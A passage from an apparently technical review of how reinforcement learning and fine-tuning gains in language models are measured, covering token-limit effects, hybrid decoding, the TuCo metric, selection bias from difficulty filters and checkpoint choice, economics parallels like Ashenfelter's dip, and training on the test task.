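RLVR can train a model to solve problems that its starting checkpoint doesn't solve in a thousand attempts, at least on tasks that reward a shortcut the model has rarely or never used. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the training runs of early 2025 rarely did this in ordinary mathematics and programming. These findings are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about how far each one generalises.

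### Finishing, reliability and reach

A reasoning model can fail because it runs out of tokens. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates these failures from others in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All 20 started from "thinking" models that already wrote long reasoning before answering, so the comparison is with a post-trained checkpoint, not a base model.

With one attempt per problem, the score is the share of answers that finish within the token limit multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct. Any change in the score therefore splits exactly into two parts:

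- Finishing: the change in the share finished × the trained model's accuracy on finished answers.
- Reliability: the starting model's share finished × the change in accuracy on finished answers.

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for 67.5%. Finishing more answers contributes 30% × 75% = 22.5 points and higher accuracy on finished answers contributes 60% × 5% = 3 points, for a total gain of 25.5. This split depends on a convention. If we multiplied the change in finishing rate by the starting model's accuracy instead, the parts would be 21 and 4.5 points.

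Yang then separates out a third part, reach, for problems that the starting model seems unable to solve. A problem counts as unsolved if the model finishes all eight attempts and gets them all wrong. To calculate reach, Yang takes the trained model's summed one-attempt score on the problems the starting model left unsolved, subtracts the starting model's summed one-attempt score on the problems the trained model left unsolved, and divides the result by the total number of problems. Finishing and reliability then cover the rest, so nothing is counted twice.

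The subtraction accounts for chance. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so even two identical models would each appear to solve problems the other can't.

The starting models often ran out of tokens at limits of 4,000 and 8,000. At those limits, changes in how often models finished made up 82% of the combined size of the finishing and reliability changes. Some of those changes were losses, because models trained to write longer answers finish less often under a tight limit. Yang also selected the problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44% at that limit, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

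A fairer comparison gives each model the length limit it had during its own training. The figures below are average changes, in percentage points, on 300 physics problems at those limits.

| Group of trained models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose starting model nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

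Reach averaged 0.3 points over all 20 and never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on any of four physics and mathematics sets. The 0.2 for reliability in the top row is probably too low, because the problems that a model newly finishes tend to be hard, which lowers its accuracy on finished answers. When Yang used only problems that both models usually finished, reliability in that group rose by 2.1 points.

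Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. For 121 of them, Yang first gave the starting model 56 more attempts, and it solved 87. Of the remaining 34, 22 were no longer solved by the trained model alone when Yang sampled both models again, and nine differed only in the form of the answer. That left three real differences between the models. Yang read the solutions to the other 23 problems and found two more, for a total of five out of 144.

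Language models then compared correct and incorrect derivations for problems that the starting model sometimes solved. In 26 cases they identified a step that decided the outcome, and each step also appeared in the starting model's samples. In 17 of the 26, the starting model had written the step in a wrong solution but had not carried it through.

The main weakness is how Yang defines reach. If the starting model never solves a problem but leaves at least one of its eight attempts unfinished, Yang counts a gain on that problem as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems account for about a third of the gain where the starting model often ran out of tokens, and about a tenth elsewhere.

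Giving the starting model more tokens doesn't always let it solve these problems. With 64,000 tokens, it matched 44% of the trained models' wins on them in the group that often ran out of tokens, but only 8% in the other group. Counting these problems as unsolved by the starting model would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, which was trained for 3,000 steps and is a successor to the model at the centre of the dispute. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five real physics cases. Yang's results therefore don't refute the claim that long training adds something, although reach stays small for most of the 20 models under either definition.

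The main physics set also limits how much reach the test can detect, because it contains only problems that another 8B model could sometimes solve. Yang repeated the test on 671 unfiltered physics problems and found at most 1.8 points of reach.

The same definitions complicate the symbol-rewriting result. The base model failed on hard problems largely because its one-step-at-a-time solutions didn't fit in 256 tokens, and it might have solved some of them with a higher limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues can point directly to the merged moves as new behaviour, but whether the solved problems were beyond the base model depends on the token limit.

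Yang advises developers to compare the models at or above the length limit used in training and report how many answers finish. Three of the 20 models scored below their starting checkpoints on physics at 16,000 tokens but not at their own, longer limits.

### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where in a solution the gain arises, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained directly from it with reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

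They then let the two models write solutions together. At each position, both models read the text so far and rank the possible next tokens. If they agree on the most probable token, the next token is a sample from the base model. If they disagree, it is the trained model's top choice. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the hybrid scored 18.44%. The share of the gain recovered is

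(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5%

with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the share was between 86% and 107% for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

The 4% disagreement rate is more informative than the 90.5% recovery, because we could not have known beforehand how rarely the models disagree. The hybrid takes the trained model's choice wherever the two models differ, so if both always wrote their most probable token, it would reproduce the trained model's output exactly. With some randomness in the sampling, we should still expect a high recovery.

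Even a small share of borrowed tokens can have a large influence, because the rest of the answer builds on them. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 borrowed tokens per answer. Its answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's, which averaged 3,248 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which of these tokens matter. The trained model begins nearly all its answers with "Alright", and the hybrid always does. The results below show what simpler changes to the base model achieve.

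| Condition | pass@1 (%) | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35% |
| Same opening, base model's own top token wherever the two disagree | 14.74 | 51% |
| Hybrid | 18.44 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 100% |

One opening word recovered about a third of the gain, which looks much more like elicitation than new mathematical ability. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points, mostly from the particular tokens the trained model chose. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut its score to 4.48%, so checking seems to help only at the right moment. Zhang and colleagues note that these shares aren't separate causal contributions, since the later tokens may help only because of how the answer began.

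They also measured pass@k with hundreds of samples per problem:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The base model catches up with the post-trained model at k = 256, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Some of this may be due to lucky guesses, because the base model gives more varied final answers (9.4 different ones in 16 attempts, against 8.0 for the post-trained model) and so has more chances to hit the right number.

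The hybrid beats the trained model by 6.1 points at k = 256, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. Its lead over the base model is about as large but less certain. The trained model's choices are therefore useful even at a k where its own curve shows no advantage. A flat result at large k shows that training didn't widen the set of problems solved under those settings, but it doesn't show that the model learned nothing.

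Yang finds that the starting model already writes the decisive steps, while Zhang and colleagues find that a few tokens the base model would not choose account for most of the gain. These findings are compatible because a model can write a step in one answer out of eight and still give a different continuation higher probability at the point where the step is needed. On this reading, RLVR mainly improves the model's choice of what to do next. This reading is tentative because Yang studied models that already reasoned at length, and Zhang and colleagues did not.

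### How much of the computation comes from fine-tuning?

The methods so far compare answers. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) instead measures how much fine-tuning contributes to the computation behind one response. The method requires the weights of both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, but no new training or known correct answers.

A language model of the usual design keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Each layer reads the hidden states and adds its own output to them. Let x be the hidden states that reach a layer when the fine-tuned model processes a prompt. Nuti and colleagues split the layer's output into two parts:

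- The pretraining part is what the same layer of the pretrained model would output if it received x.
- The fine-tuning part is the fine-tuned layer's output minus the pretraining part.

They add up each part over all the layers, keep the result for the last token of the prompt, and measure its size by summing the absolute values of its entries. If P is the size of the summed pretraining part and F the size of the summed fine-tuning part, the tuning contribution is

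TuCo = F / (P + F)

This always lies between 0 and 1. With P = 90 and F = 10, it is 0.1.

Nuti and colleagues checked TuCo in several ways. Multiplying the fine-tuning part by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 while the model ran changed its behaviour. Choosing the best factor for each subject raised accuracy on 71% of the 57 subjects in MMLU, although the improvements averaged only 1 to 3%. For eight of nine models, a random chat prompt had a higher TuCo than ordinary web text at least 89% of the time, as we would expect if fine-tuning mostly affects chat. For the ninth model, the figure was 63%. TuCo also tended to be lower on adversarial prompts, which people write to get around safety training.

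They also prove a bound on how far apart the two models' final hidden states can be. It has the form

distance ≤ L × M × (1 + K)^L × β / (1 − β)

where L is the number of layers, M the largest output of the pretraining part, K a limit on how sharply that output can change, and β the highest value of a similar ratio at any layer. If β is zero, the models end in the same state. But the bound grows very fast with depth. With 32 layers and K = 1, the factor (1 + K)^L is over four billion, so a small β does not guarantee a small difference in practice.

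TuCo's pretraining part comes from feeding the pretrained layers hidden states that the fine-tuned model produced, and the pretrained model on its own might never reach those states. A causal effect compares the outcomes with and without fine-tuning, but TuCo never uses the response without it. A TuCo of 0.1 therefore does not mean that fine-tuning caused 10% of the response, or that there is a 10% chance it changed the answer.

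The size of a change also doesn't reliably predict its effect on the answer. A tiny change can decide between two nearly tied answers, while a large one may leave the same answer on top. Changes in different layers can cancel in the sum even if they affected the computation in between. TuCo also has no sign, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made the answer better or worse.

Nuti and colleagues give an example in which a model's internal activity and output changed in opposite directions. As they put more examples of refusals before a harmless question, TuCo rose, while the difference between the two models' final states at first fell. They see this as a reason to look inside the model, which may be right for studying its mechanisms, but output is what matters for measuring a stage's effect.

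The scaling experiment is closer to a causal test because it changes the computation and measures the effect. Multiplying the fine-tuning part by zero would recover the pretrained model, apart from any changes to the input and output layers, so comparing factors of zero and one amounts to running both models and comparing their answers.

### What "already in the base" can mean

A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so every correct solution has some chance of appearing. With unlimited attempts, the base model would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues point out that even picking tokens at random would eventually work. The claim that "the base model can already do this" is therefore meaningful only if we say how many attempts we allow.

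Sampling also can't show that a probability is zero. If a model fails all n attempts, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 31% for the eight attempts Yang uses to define an unsolved problem in the physics study, and 0.3% for the 1,024 attempts in the symbol-rewriting study. "Unsolved" is therefore much weaker evidence of inability in the physics study, which is why Yang's extra samples overturned so many cases.

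*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses "effective support" to mean the solutions a model produces often enough to find within a realistic sampling budget. Effective support depends on the sampling settings as well as the weights. Yue et al. and Zhang et al. both used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens at each position, up to a combined probability of 95%. A solution that needs a token outside that group can't appear in their tests, even though the model gives it some probability.

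The right sampling budget depends on how the model will be used. Someone with one question and no way to check the answer has a budget of one attempt. Someone looking for working malicious code can run every candidate and might try thousands. A developer planning RLVR needs to know how often the model succeeds during training, because a problem it never solves there gives it no correct answer to reinforce. A solution that turns up once in five attempts and one that turns up once in 100,000 are both "in the base", but ordinary training with eight samples per problem will almost never produce the rarer one.

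A model may also be able to do every step of a solution without being able to put the steps together. Qu therefore proposes testing the individual steps separately from the complete solution. If the model often produces complete solutions, training can make them more frequent. If it can do each step but rarely produces a complete solution, the obstacle is combining the steps. If it can't do the steps, it probably needs other data before reinforcement learning can help.

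In Qu's experiments with three small models on synthetic tasks, some checkpoints that performed every step reliably did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

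## How does choosing the data bias the estimate?

Developers often pick training problems that the base model failed or seems close to solving, then keep the answers and checkpoints that turned out well. These choices can make sense for training but still distort the measurement of what the training did.

Suppose a developer takes the trained model's average score on the examples selected for training and subtracts the base model's average score on the examples left out. Writing E for an average, this is

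E[Y(1) | selected] − E[Y(0) | unselected]

The missing quantity is E[Y(0) | selected], the score that the selected examples would have had without training. Subtracting it and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but splits it into two parts:

(E[Y(1) | selected] − E[Y(0) | selected]) + (E[Y(0) | selected] − E[Y(0) | unselected])

The first bracket is the ATT, the effect on the selected examples. The second is selection bias, the gap the two groups would have shown without training. In the invented table of four mathematics families, the developer picked the two hardest, so the comparison gives 40 − 75 = −35. The ATT is 25 and the selection bias is 15 − 75 = −60, which add up to −35.

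A developer who wants the average effect over the whole pool has one more correction to make. If a share *s* of the pool is selected, then

ATT − ATE = (1 − *s*) × (ATT − effect on the unselected)

In the invented table, *s* is one half and the effects are 25 and 5, so the ATT is 10 points higher than the ATE. Random selection makes both the gap and this difference zero on average.

A developer who saves the base checkpoint can test it on the selected examples and remove the gap directly. This fails if the developer reuses the scores from the selection step, because those scores are biased in a predictable direction.

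### Problems that the base model failed

Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts. The base model solves half of them 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. The developer samples one answer per prompt and keeps the prompts the model got wrong, on average 400 hard ones and 100 easy ones. The stage then adds 10 percentage points to the pass rate on every prompt.

| True pass rate of the base | Prompts kept | Recorded base score | Base, sampled again | Trained model |
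|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 100 | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| All kept prompts | 500 | 0 | 32 | 42 |

Subtracting the recorded score gives a gain of 42 points, but training caused only 10 of them. The other 32 are regression to the mean. The kept prompts include some that the base model usually solves but happened to miss, and it solves most of those on the next try.

Sampling the base again on the kept prompts corrects the error, since 42 − 32 = 10. A random test set that the developer puts aside before filtering also corrects it. On that set the base scores 50% and the trained model 60%, if the training carries over to new problems. The two methods agree here because every prompt gains the same amount. When gains differ between prompts, fresh samples on the kept prompts estimate the ATT and the random test set estimates the ATE. Scores on the training prompts may also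 reflect memorised answers.

A stricter filter does not eliminate the bias. If the developer keeps only prompts that the base fails eight times in a row, about 84 remain, nearly all of the harder kind. The base still solves 20% of them on a fresh attempt, so a recorded score of zero is 20 points too low. Looser filters let in many prompts that the model can already solve. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) kept a prompt if the model got it wrong at least once in four samples. A prompt that the model gets right 90% of the time passes that filter 34% of the time.

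Schröder trained Qwen3-4B to predict what short programs in the language Lua print. The original exam had 889 programs that the base model had failed in all four sampled attempts. After one round of training, four runs that differed only in their seeds raised the number of correct answers from 12 to between 92 and 131, an average gain of about 12 percentage points. Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without looking at the base model's answers. On that exam, the first round raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%, and the confidence interval for the gain included zero. Two more rounds added 5.0 and 2.9 percentage points, so the method did work, but its clear gains came in the later rounds rather than the first, as the original exam had suggested.

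The results on the new exam also show how selection could have produced the first gain. After the first round, accuracy fell by 37.1 points on programs the base had got right and rose by 3.8 points on those it had got wrong. The second group is eleven times as large, so the two changes nearly cancel. An exam made only of programs the base had got wrong would have shown only the rise. Schröder concludes that the first gain on the original exam was largely due to selection. That may be too strong, because 3.8 points is only about a third of the rise on the original exam. Other differences between the exams probably contributed, such as the number of program templates (25 in the original, 78 in the new one).

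Both exams used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Schröder ran the base model twice and got the same results, so repeating the test in the same way would not have revealed the problem. Greedy decoding hides the noise, but a small change to the weights can still change a borderline answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Getting a fresh baseline requires sampling answers or using new problems.

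### The same problem in job training

Economists encountered this problem decades earlier. Smith's *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs* describes "Ashenfelter's dip", the regular finding that people's average earnings fall shortly before they enter a training programme. People often enrol because they have lost a job or had a bad year. Many would have earned more the following year anyway, so a before-and-after comparison wrongly includes that recovery in the programme's estimated effect.

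Ashenfelter and Card (1984), in *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings to Estimate the Effect of Training*, studied men who entered a US federal training programme in 1976. Between 1970 and 1975, the trainees' real annual earnings fell by about $200, while those of a comparison group rose by about $1,700. Programme staff had instructions to enrol people who had recently struggled to find work.

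Even with a comparison group, the same data can make a training programme look mildly useful or clearly harmful, depending on which year's earnings are assumed to have decided who enrolled. Ashenfelter and Card compared trainees' earnings growth with the comparison group's, between years equally far before and after the assumed year of selection. For men who finished training in 1976, assuming selection on 1976 earnings gave gains of $9 and $439 a year, depending on the follow-up year. Assuming selection on 1975 earnings gave losses of $736 and $873.

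Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, used data from a large social experiment, which showed what participants would have earned without the programme. They found that neither before-and-after comparisons nor comparisons of earnings growth gave credible estimates. People enrolled because of changes in their labour force status (whether they were working, looking for work or doing neither), rather than changes in earnings or employment. Adjusting only for past earnings therefore missed much of the difference between participants and non-participants.

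Model developers have an easier task because they usually have the filter's code and so know exactly what decided the selection. They can also sample a second answer from a frozen model, and its luck is independent of the first answer's, whereas a worker's bad spell can depress earnings for several years.

### Problems that look learnable

Even with a correct baseline, the average effect on the selected problems (the ATT) may be very different from the average effect on all problems (the ATE). Developers often look for problems that the model is close to solving, because training should help most there. If they choose well, the ATT will be higher than the ATE.

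He, Li and colleagues (2026) select problems this way in *Beyond Correctness*. They gave Qwen3-8B about 12,800 mathematics problems, with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,048 tokens. When the model finished its answer and got it wrong, they gave it up to four more attempts with sampling. In two "blind" attempts the model saw only the problem, and in two "audits" it also saw the failed solution to check. They call a problem compute-responsive if at least one of these attempts succeeded. They found 1,065 such problems and set aside 106 for validation and 106 for testing.

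They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 616 examples each, varying only where the examples came from. The mixed test adds problems the base model had solved and problems it had failed in every attempt. All figures are percentages correct with greedy decoding.

| Training examples | Validation (106) | Test (106) | Mixed test (735) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.6 |
| Wrong answers to compute-responsive problems | 29.2 | not reported | not reported |
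| Correct answers to random problems | 31.1 | 34.9 | 49.1 |
| Correct answers to already-solved problems | 40.6 | 30.2 | 49.4 |
| Correct answers to compute-responsive problems | 45.3 | 47.2 | 51.8 |

The base model scores 0.0% on the 106-problem sets because He et al. built them from problems it had failed with greedy decoding, then tested it with greedy decoding again. The zero is accurate for those problems and that decoding method, but it is a poor measure of what the base can do. The base's first blind attempt solved 12% of all 4,441 problems that it had completed and got wrong. That attempt solved 49.6% of the compute-responsive problems, slightly more than the best trained model's 45.3% or 47.2%.

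The 49.6% is itself too high, because a problem had to be solved at least once to enter the set. If each of four attempts at a problem has a 20% chance of success, the problem enters the set 59% of the time, and the first attempt succeeds in 34% of those cases. The fair baseline is therefore between 0 and 49.6%. Sampling new answers from the base model on the held-out problems would measure it.

The run trained only on wrong answers still recovered 29.2% of the failures. Some of this may come from learning a more suitable writing style, but much of it probably comes from borderline answers changing when the weights change. So 29.2% is a more useful baseline than zero for judging the other runs on the validation problems.

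Training on already-solved problems beat training on random ones by 9.5 points on the validation set but trailed by 4.7 points on the test set. Each set has 106 problems, so those gaps are ten problems and five, and the study does not show whether random or already-solved problems are better. Training on compute-responsive problems came first on both sets. Over three seeds, it averaged 45.6%, against 39.3% for already-solved problems, but He and colleagues report no repeated runs for random problems.

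These tests also consist of the kind of problem that the best run trained on. On the mixed test, the run trained on compute-responsive problems gained 47.2 points on that type and 3.9 on problems the base had failed in every attempt, but lost 13.7 on those the base had solved. The losses are partly regression to the mean in the other direction, because a problem the base has just solved can only stay the same or get worse.

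In total, about 60 problems went from wrong to right and 51 from right to wrong, a net gain of nine problems, or 1.2 points. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so the gain could easily be zero. Compute-responsive problems are also over-represented in the mixed test. For the five sources where He and colleagues give the number of problems of all three types in the original pools, weighting the types by those numbers turns the 1.2-point gain into a loss of about 1 point. Their selection method may well be better than random selection, but a recovery rate of 45% is weak evidence of how much the model improved on mathematics problems in general.

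### Keeping what did well

Developers also select after training, when they choose which checkpoint or run to report. If several runs are equally good, the one with the highest score was probably lucky, and its score will tend to fall on a new test. In Schröder's experiment, the four runs of the final recipe answered 192, 225, 241 and 218 programs correctly on the original exam. Reporting only the best run would have overstated the average score by 22 programs, or 2.5 points.

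He and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of three passes through the data. The checkpoints scored 41.5%, 45.3% and 42.5% on the validation set. The reported 45.3% is the best of the three, measured on the same problems used to choose the checkpoint. The model scored 47.2% on the separate test set, so the bias seems small here, but we couldn't have known that without the test set.

The choice of method can have the same effect. Schröder used the results of three earlier series of experiments on the original exam to design a fourth. The fourth met its success criterion on that exam but not the corresponding criteria on the new one. Fixing the criterion in advance, as Schröder did, does not help much if results on the exam have already influenced the design.

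The bias is less obvious when developers drop test items because of something that happened after training. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, describe a randomized trial of a civics course meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose the researchers compare only students whose political interest is low at the end of the trial. The course has made the persuadable students more interested, so the students who remain in the treated group are the hardest to reach. They may vote less than the low-interest students who took no course, so the course appears to lower turnout. Montgomery and colleagues show that such bias can have any size and either sign. They also found that 46.7% of 75 experimental papers from three leading political science journals conditioned on a variable that the treatment might have changed.

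Scoring only a language model's finished answers creates the same bias. Suppose a test has 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. The base model finishes only the easy ones and gets 90% of them right. After training, the model finishes everything and gets 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones right. The overall score rises from 45% to 60%, but accuracy on finished answers falls from 90% to 60%, even though the model got no worse at either kind of problem. Counting unfinished answers as wrong for both models avoids this.

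Dropping items that didn't change also selects on the outcome. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 exam questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher. Among 454 questions that Llama 3 rarely solved, Llama 3.1 did clearly better on 163 and worse on none. Among 187 that Llama 3 nearly always solved, it did worse on 105 and better on none. This looks like strong regression to the mean, which is partly how Cacioli interprets it.

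However, Cacioli first excluded questions that both models always got right or both always got wrong. A question that the older model always failed could therefore stay in the analysis only if the newer model solved it at least once, so every such question showed an improvement. The threshold for a clear change is also low. For the Llama pair, it is a difference of two answers in ten, which would occur by chance about 50% of the time on a question that both models solve half the time. Cacioli also reports results for all 2,000 questions, where 11.0% improved and 10.3% got worse. Those figures avoid the bias from excluding questions but still use the low threshold.

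### Filters that change the mix of topics

A difficulty filter usually changes the mix of topics as well. Suppose a pool has 1,000 algebra problems and 1,000 geometry problems, and the filter keeps 200 algebra problems and 800 geometry problems. A random sample of the same size would have about 500 of each. Suppose also that a problem's difficulty doesn't affect what the model learns from it, and that every 100 training problems on a topic raise the score on that topic by one point.

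Suppose data filtered for hard problems add 2 points in algebra and 8 in geometry, while random data add 5 in each. On a test with equal numbers of both, both runs gain 5 points. On a test that is 80% geometry, the filtered run gains 6.8 points and the random run gains 5. A developer would conclude that hard problems are better for training, but the filter only supplied more geometry problems.

In the compute-responsive study, the filter caused a mild shift of this kind in the mix of problem sources. The share of problems that passed ranged from 4.4% for AIME competition problems to 9.3% for NuminaMath, a large collection. NuminaMath supplied 39% of the original problems and 44% of the selected ones. The run trained on compute-responsive problems led on test problems from every source, which makes it less likely that one source explains its lead. The training sets could still have differed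 in their mix of sources, because He and colleagues report matching them for size but not for source. The Apertus filter for reasoning traces separated mathematics from instruction following much more sharply.

Developers can prevent this by filtering within each topic, so that the selected data and the random comparison contain the same number of problems from each. If they want the filter to change the mix of topics, they can compare the selected data with a random sample that has the same new mix. In both cases, the remaining difference comes from the choice of problems within topics.

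### How current selection methods create these biases

Difficulty filters are common in reinforcement learning because many algorithms compare several answers to the same problem. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Dynamic sampling therefore keeps only problems with mixed results. With eight answers per problem, it keeps a problem with a 50% pass rate 99% of the time, one with a 10% pass rate 57% of the time, and one with a 99% pass rate 8% of the time. The selected problems are the ones the model can learn the most from, so the ATT is likely to be higher than the ATE.

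Dynamic sampling also repeats the selection as the model changes. Problems leave the training batch once the model solves them reliably, and harder ones enter once it sometimes solves them. So accuracy on the kept problems can stay near the middle even while the model improves substantially. A developer needs a fixed, unfiltered set of problems to measure progress.

A problem can also look learnable when it isn't. In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) replaced the rewards for half of a set of candidate problems with coin flips. A rule that picks problems with pass rates closest to 50% favoured the corrupted ones, because a coin flip gives a pass rate of 50% no matter what the model writes.

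In rejection sampling, the developer samples several answers to each problem, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. Easy problems are more likely to end up in the training set. With two attempts, a problem that the model solves 80% of the time yields at least one correct answer 96% of the time, while one that it solves 10% of the time does so only 19% of the time. For example, only 616 of He and colleagues' 853 compute-responsive training problems had a usable correct answer from a blind attempt. The kept answers also overstate the base model's ability, because they are all correct. If they were used as the baseline, even an unchanged model would seem to get worse when it answered the same problems again.

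Gradient-based selection tries to predict how much each example will help. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the model's loss, or error, fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let G_p be the gradient for a candidate example and G_q the gradient for a sample question from the task that the developer cares about. One small training step of size η on the candidate changes the loss on the sample question by approximately

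−η × (G_q · G_p)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and the step should then reduce the loss. The LESS method ranks candidates by this kind of similarity and trains on the highest-ranked ones. It needs a backward pass for every candidate, which took 56 hours in an analysis by Zhang, Wong and colleagues. Their LESSER method took about three hours because it uses only the gradient of the output layer, which they calculate from a single forward pass.

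Both methods select examples for their expected benefit, so they are designed to make the ATT higher than the ATE. Zhang, Wong and colleagues tested whether the ranking predicts the benefit. They split about 197,000 candidates into ten groups by similarity, trained a separate model on the 500 highest-ranked examples in each group and measured each model's loss on the sample questions. For Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation between group and loss averaged 0.86 with LESSER, and the more similar groups gave lower loss. A result from the top group would therefore overstate the benefit of training on the rest of the pool. Training on several groups, as they did, shows how quickly the benefit falls as similarity decreases.

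A method's selection of an example is weak evidence that the example is especially valuable. When LESS and LESSER each chose 5,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, only 3.7% of the examples chosen by either method were chosen by both. Scores after training were still similar, with an average absolute gap of 1.3 points across models, tasks and data sizes.

Gradient methods can also greatly change the mix of topics in the selected data. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Zhang, Wong and colleagues trained a model to improve at Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Only 11.8% of the training pool came from Countdown. The gradient method LESSER reached the final accuracy of random selection in 70% fewer training steps. A selector could achieve much of that gain by finding the Countdown problems, even if it couldn't tell which of them were useful. Comparing LESSER with a random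 sample drawn only from Countdown would show whether it does more than that. The sample questions that guide the selection also come from the target task, so the gain may partly reflect a closer fit to the test.

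## What if the data were chosen with the test in mind?

A developer can prepare a model for a test without showing it any test questions, for example by selecting training data that resemble the target task, as LESSER does. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task", a term that covers any use of knowledge about an evaluation to decide what a model trains on. Contamination is a narrower term, meaning that test questions, or close copies of them, got into the training data.

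Researchers agree that contamination is a fault, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They find it in the pretraining of several well-known open models. Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering, and those of Llama 3 and Gemma chose their data mixtures by comparing benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the pretraining tokens.

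Searching for leaked questions doesn't detect whether training data was chosen with the test in mind. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a thorough search that checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A training set could pass that search and still consist entirely of exercises in the same form as the test.

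### Older and newer models at equal compute

To measure how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They split the models at November 2023 because developers began to report practices such as including instruction data in pretraining around then. Moving the cutoff by two months in either direction did not change the findings.

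Newer models might score higher simply because they had more compute. The researchers therefore estimated each model's pretraining compute C as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is accuracy, and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. The first term is zero until log C reaches c_e, and then accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

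They then gave every model the same task practice before testing it again. The practice consisted of three passes through about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and three through about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The lead on MMLU fell from 7.3 points to −0.5, and there was no longer a significant lead on either test. Older models gained much more from the practice than newer ones.

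Equal practice can be unfair if the training settings suit one group better. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2, got worse at the standard learning rate, so the researchers used a rate ten times lower for them. As a further check, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models' rates unchanged. This moved the newer models' lead on MMLU only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

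They also recreated the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of the larger ones for one pass on the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead vanished after both groups received further task training. Task training caused this gap by design, so the experiment shows that the remedy can remove a gap of that kind.

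The most convincing evidence comes from changing the form of the questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, two tests of school-level knowledge and common sense, normally use "cloze" scoring. The model doesn't see a list of options, and the evaluator picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers listed the options and asked for one of them, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Using cloze scoring on MMLU made the lead disappear.

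If newer models had memorised the questions, we would expect them to lead in both forms. Their advantage seems to be mostly skill at answering multiple-choice questions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives separate evidence that this is a distinct skill. In one pretraining run, the model became competent at completing factual sentences around step 70,000 and at answering multiple-choice questions around step 99,000.

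### What the causal claim assumes

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state the assumptions needed to conclude that task training caused the newer models' lead. They assume that a model's date affects its compute and how much it trains on the test task (T). Compute may also affect T, and date, compute and T all affect accuracy. Outsiders can't observe T, but fine-tuning every model on the same data is meant to make T equal across models. Any lead that remains is the direct effect of being newer, and the part that goes through T is the indirect effect. The estimates below are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

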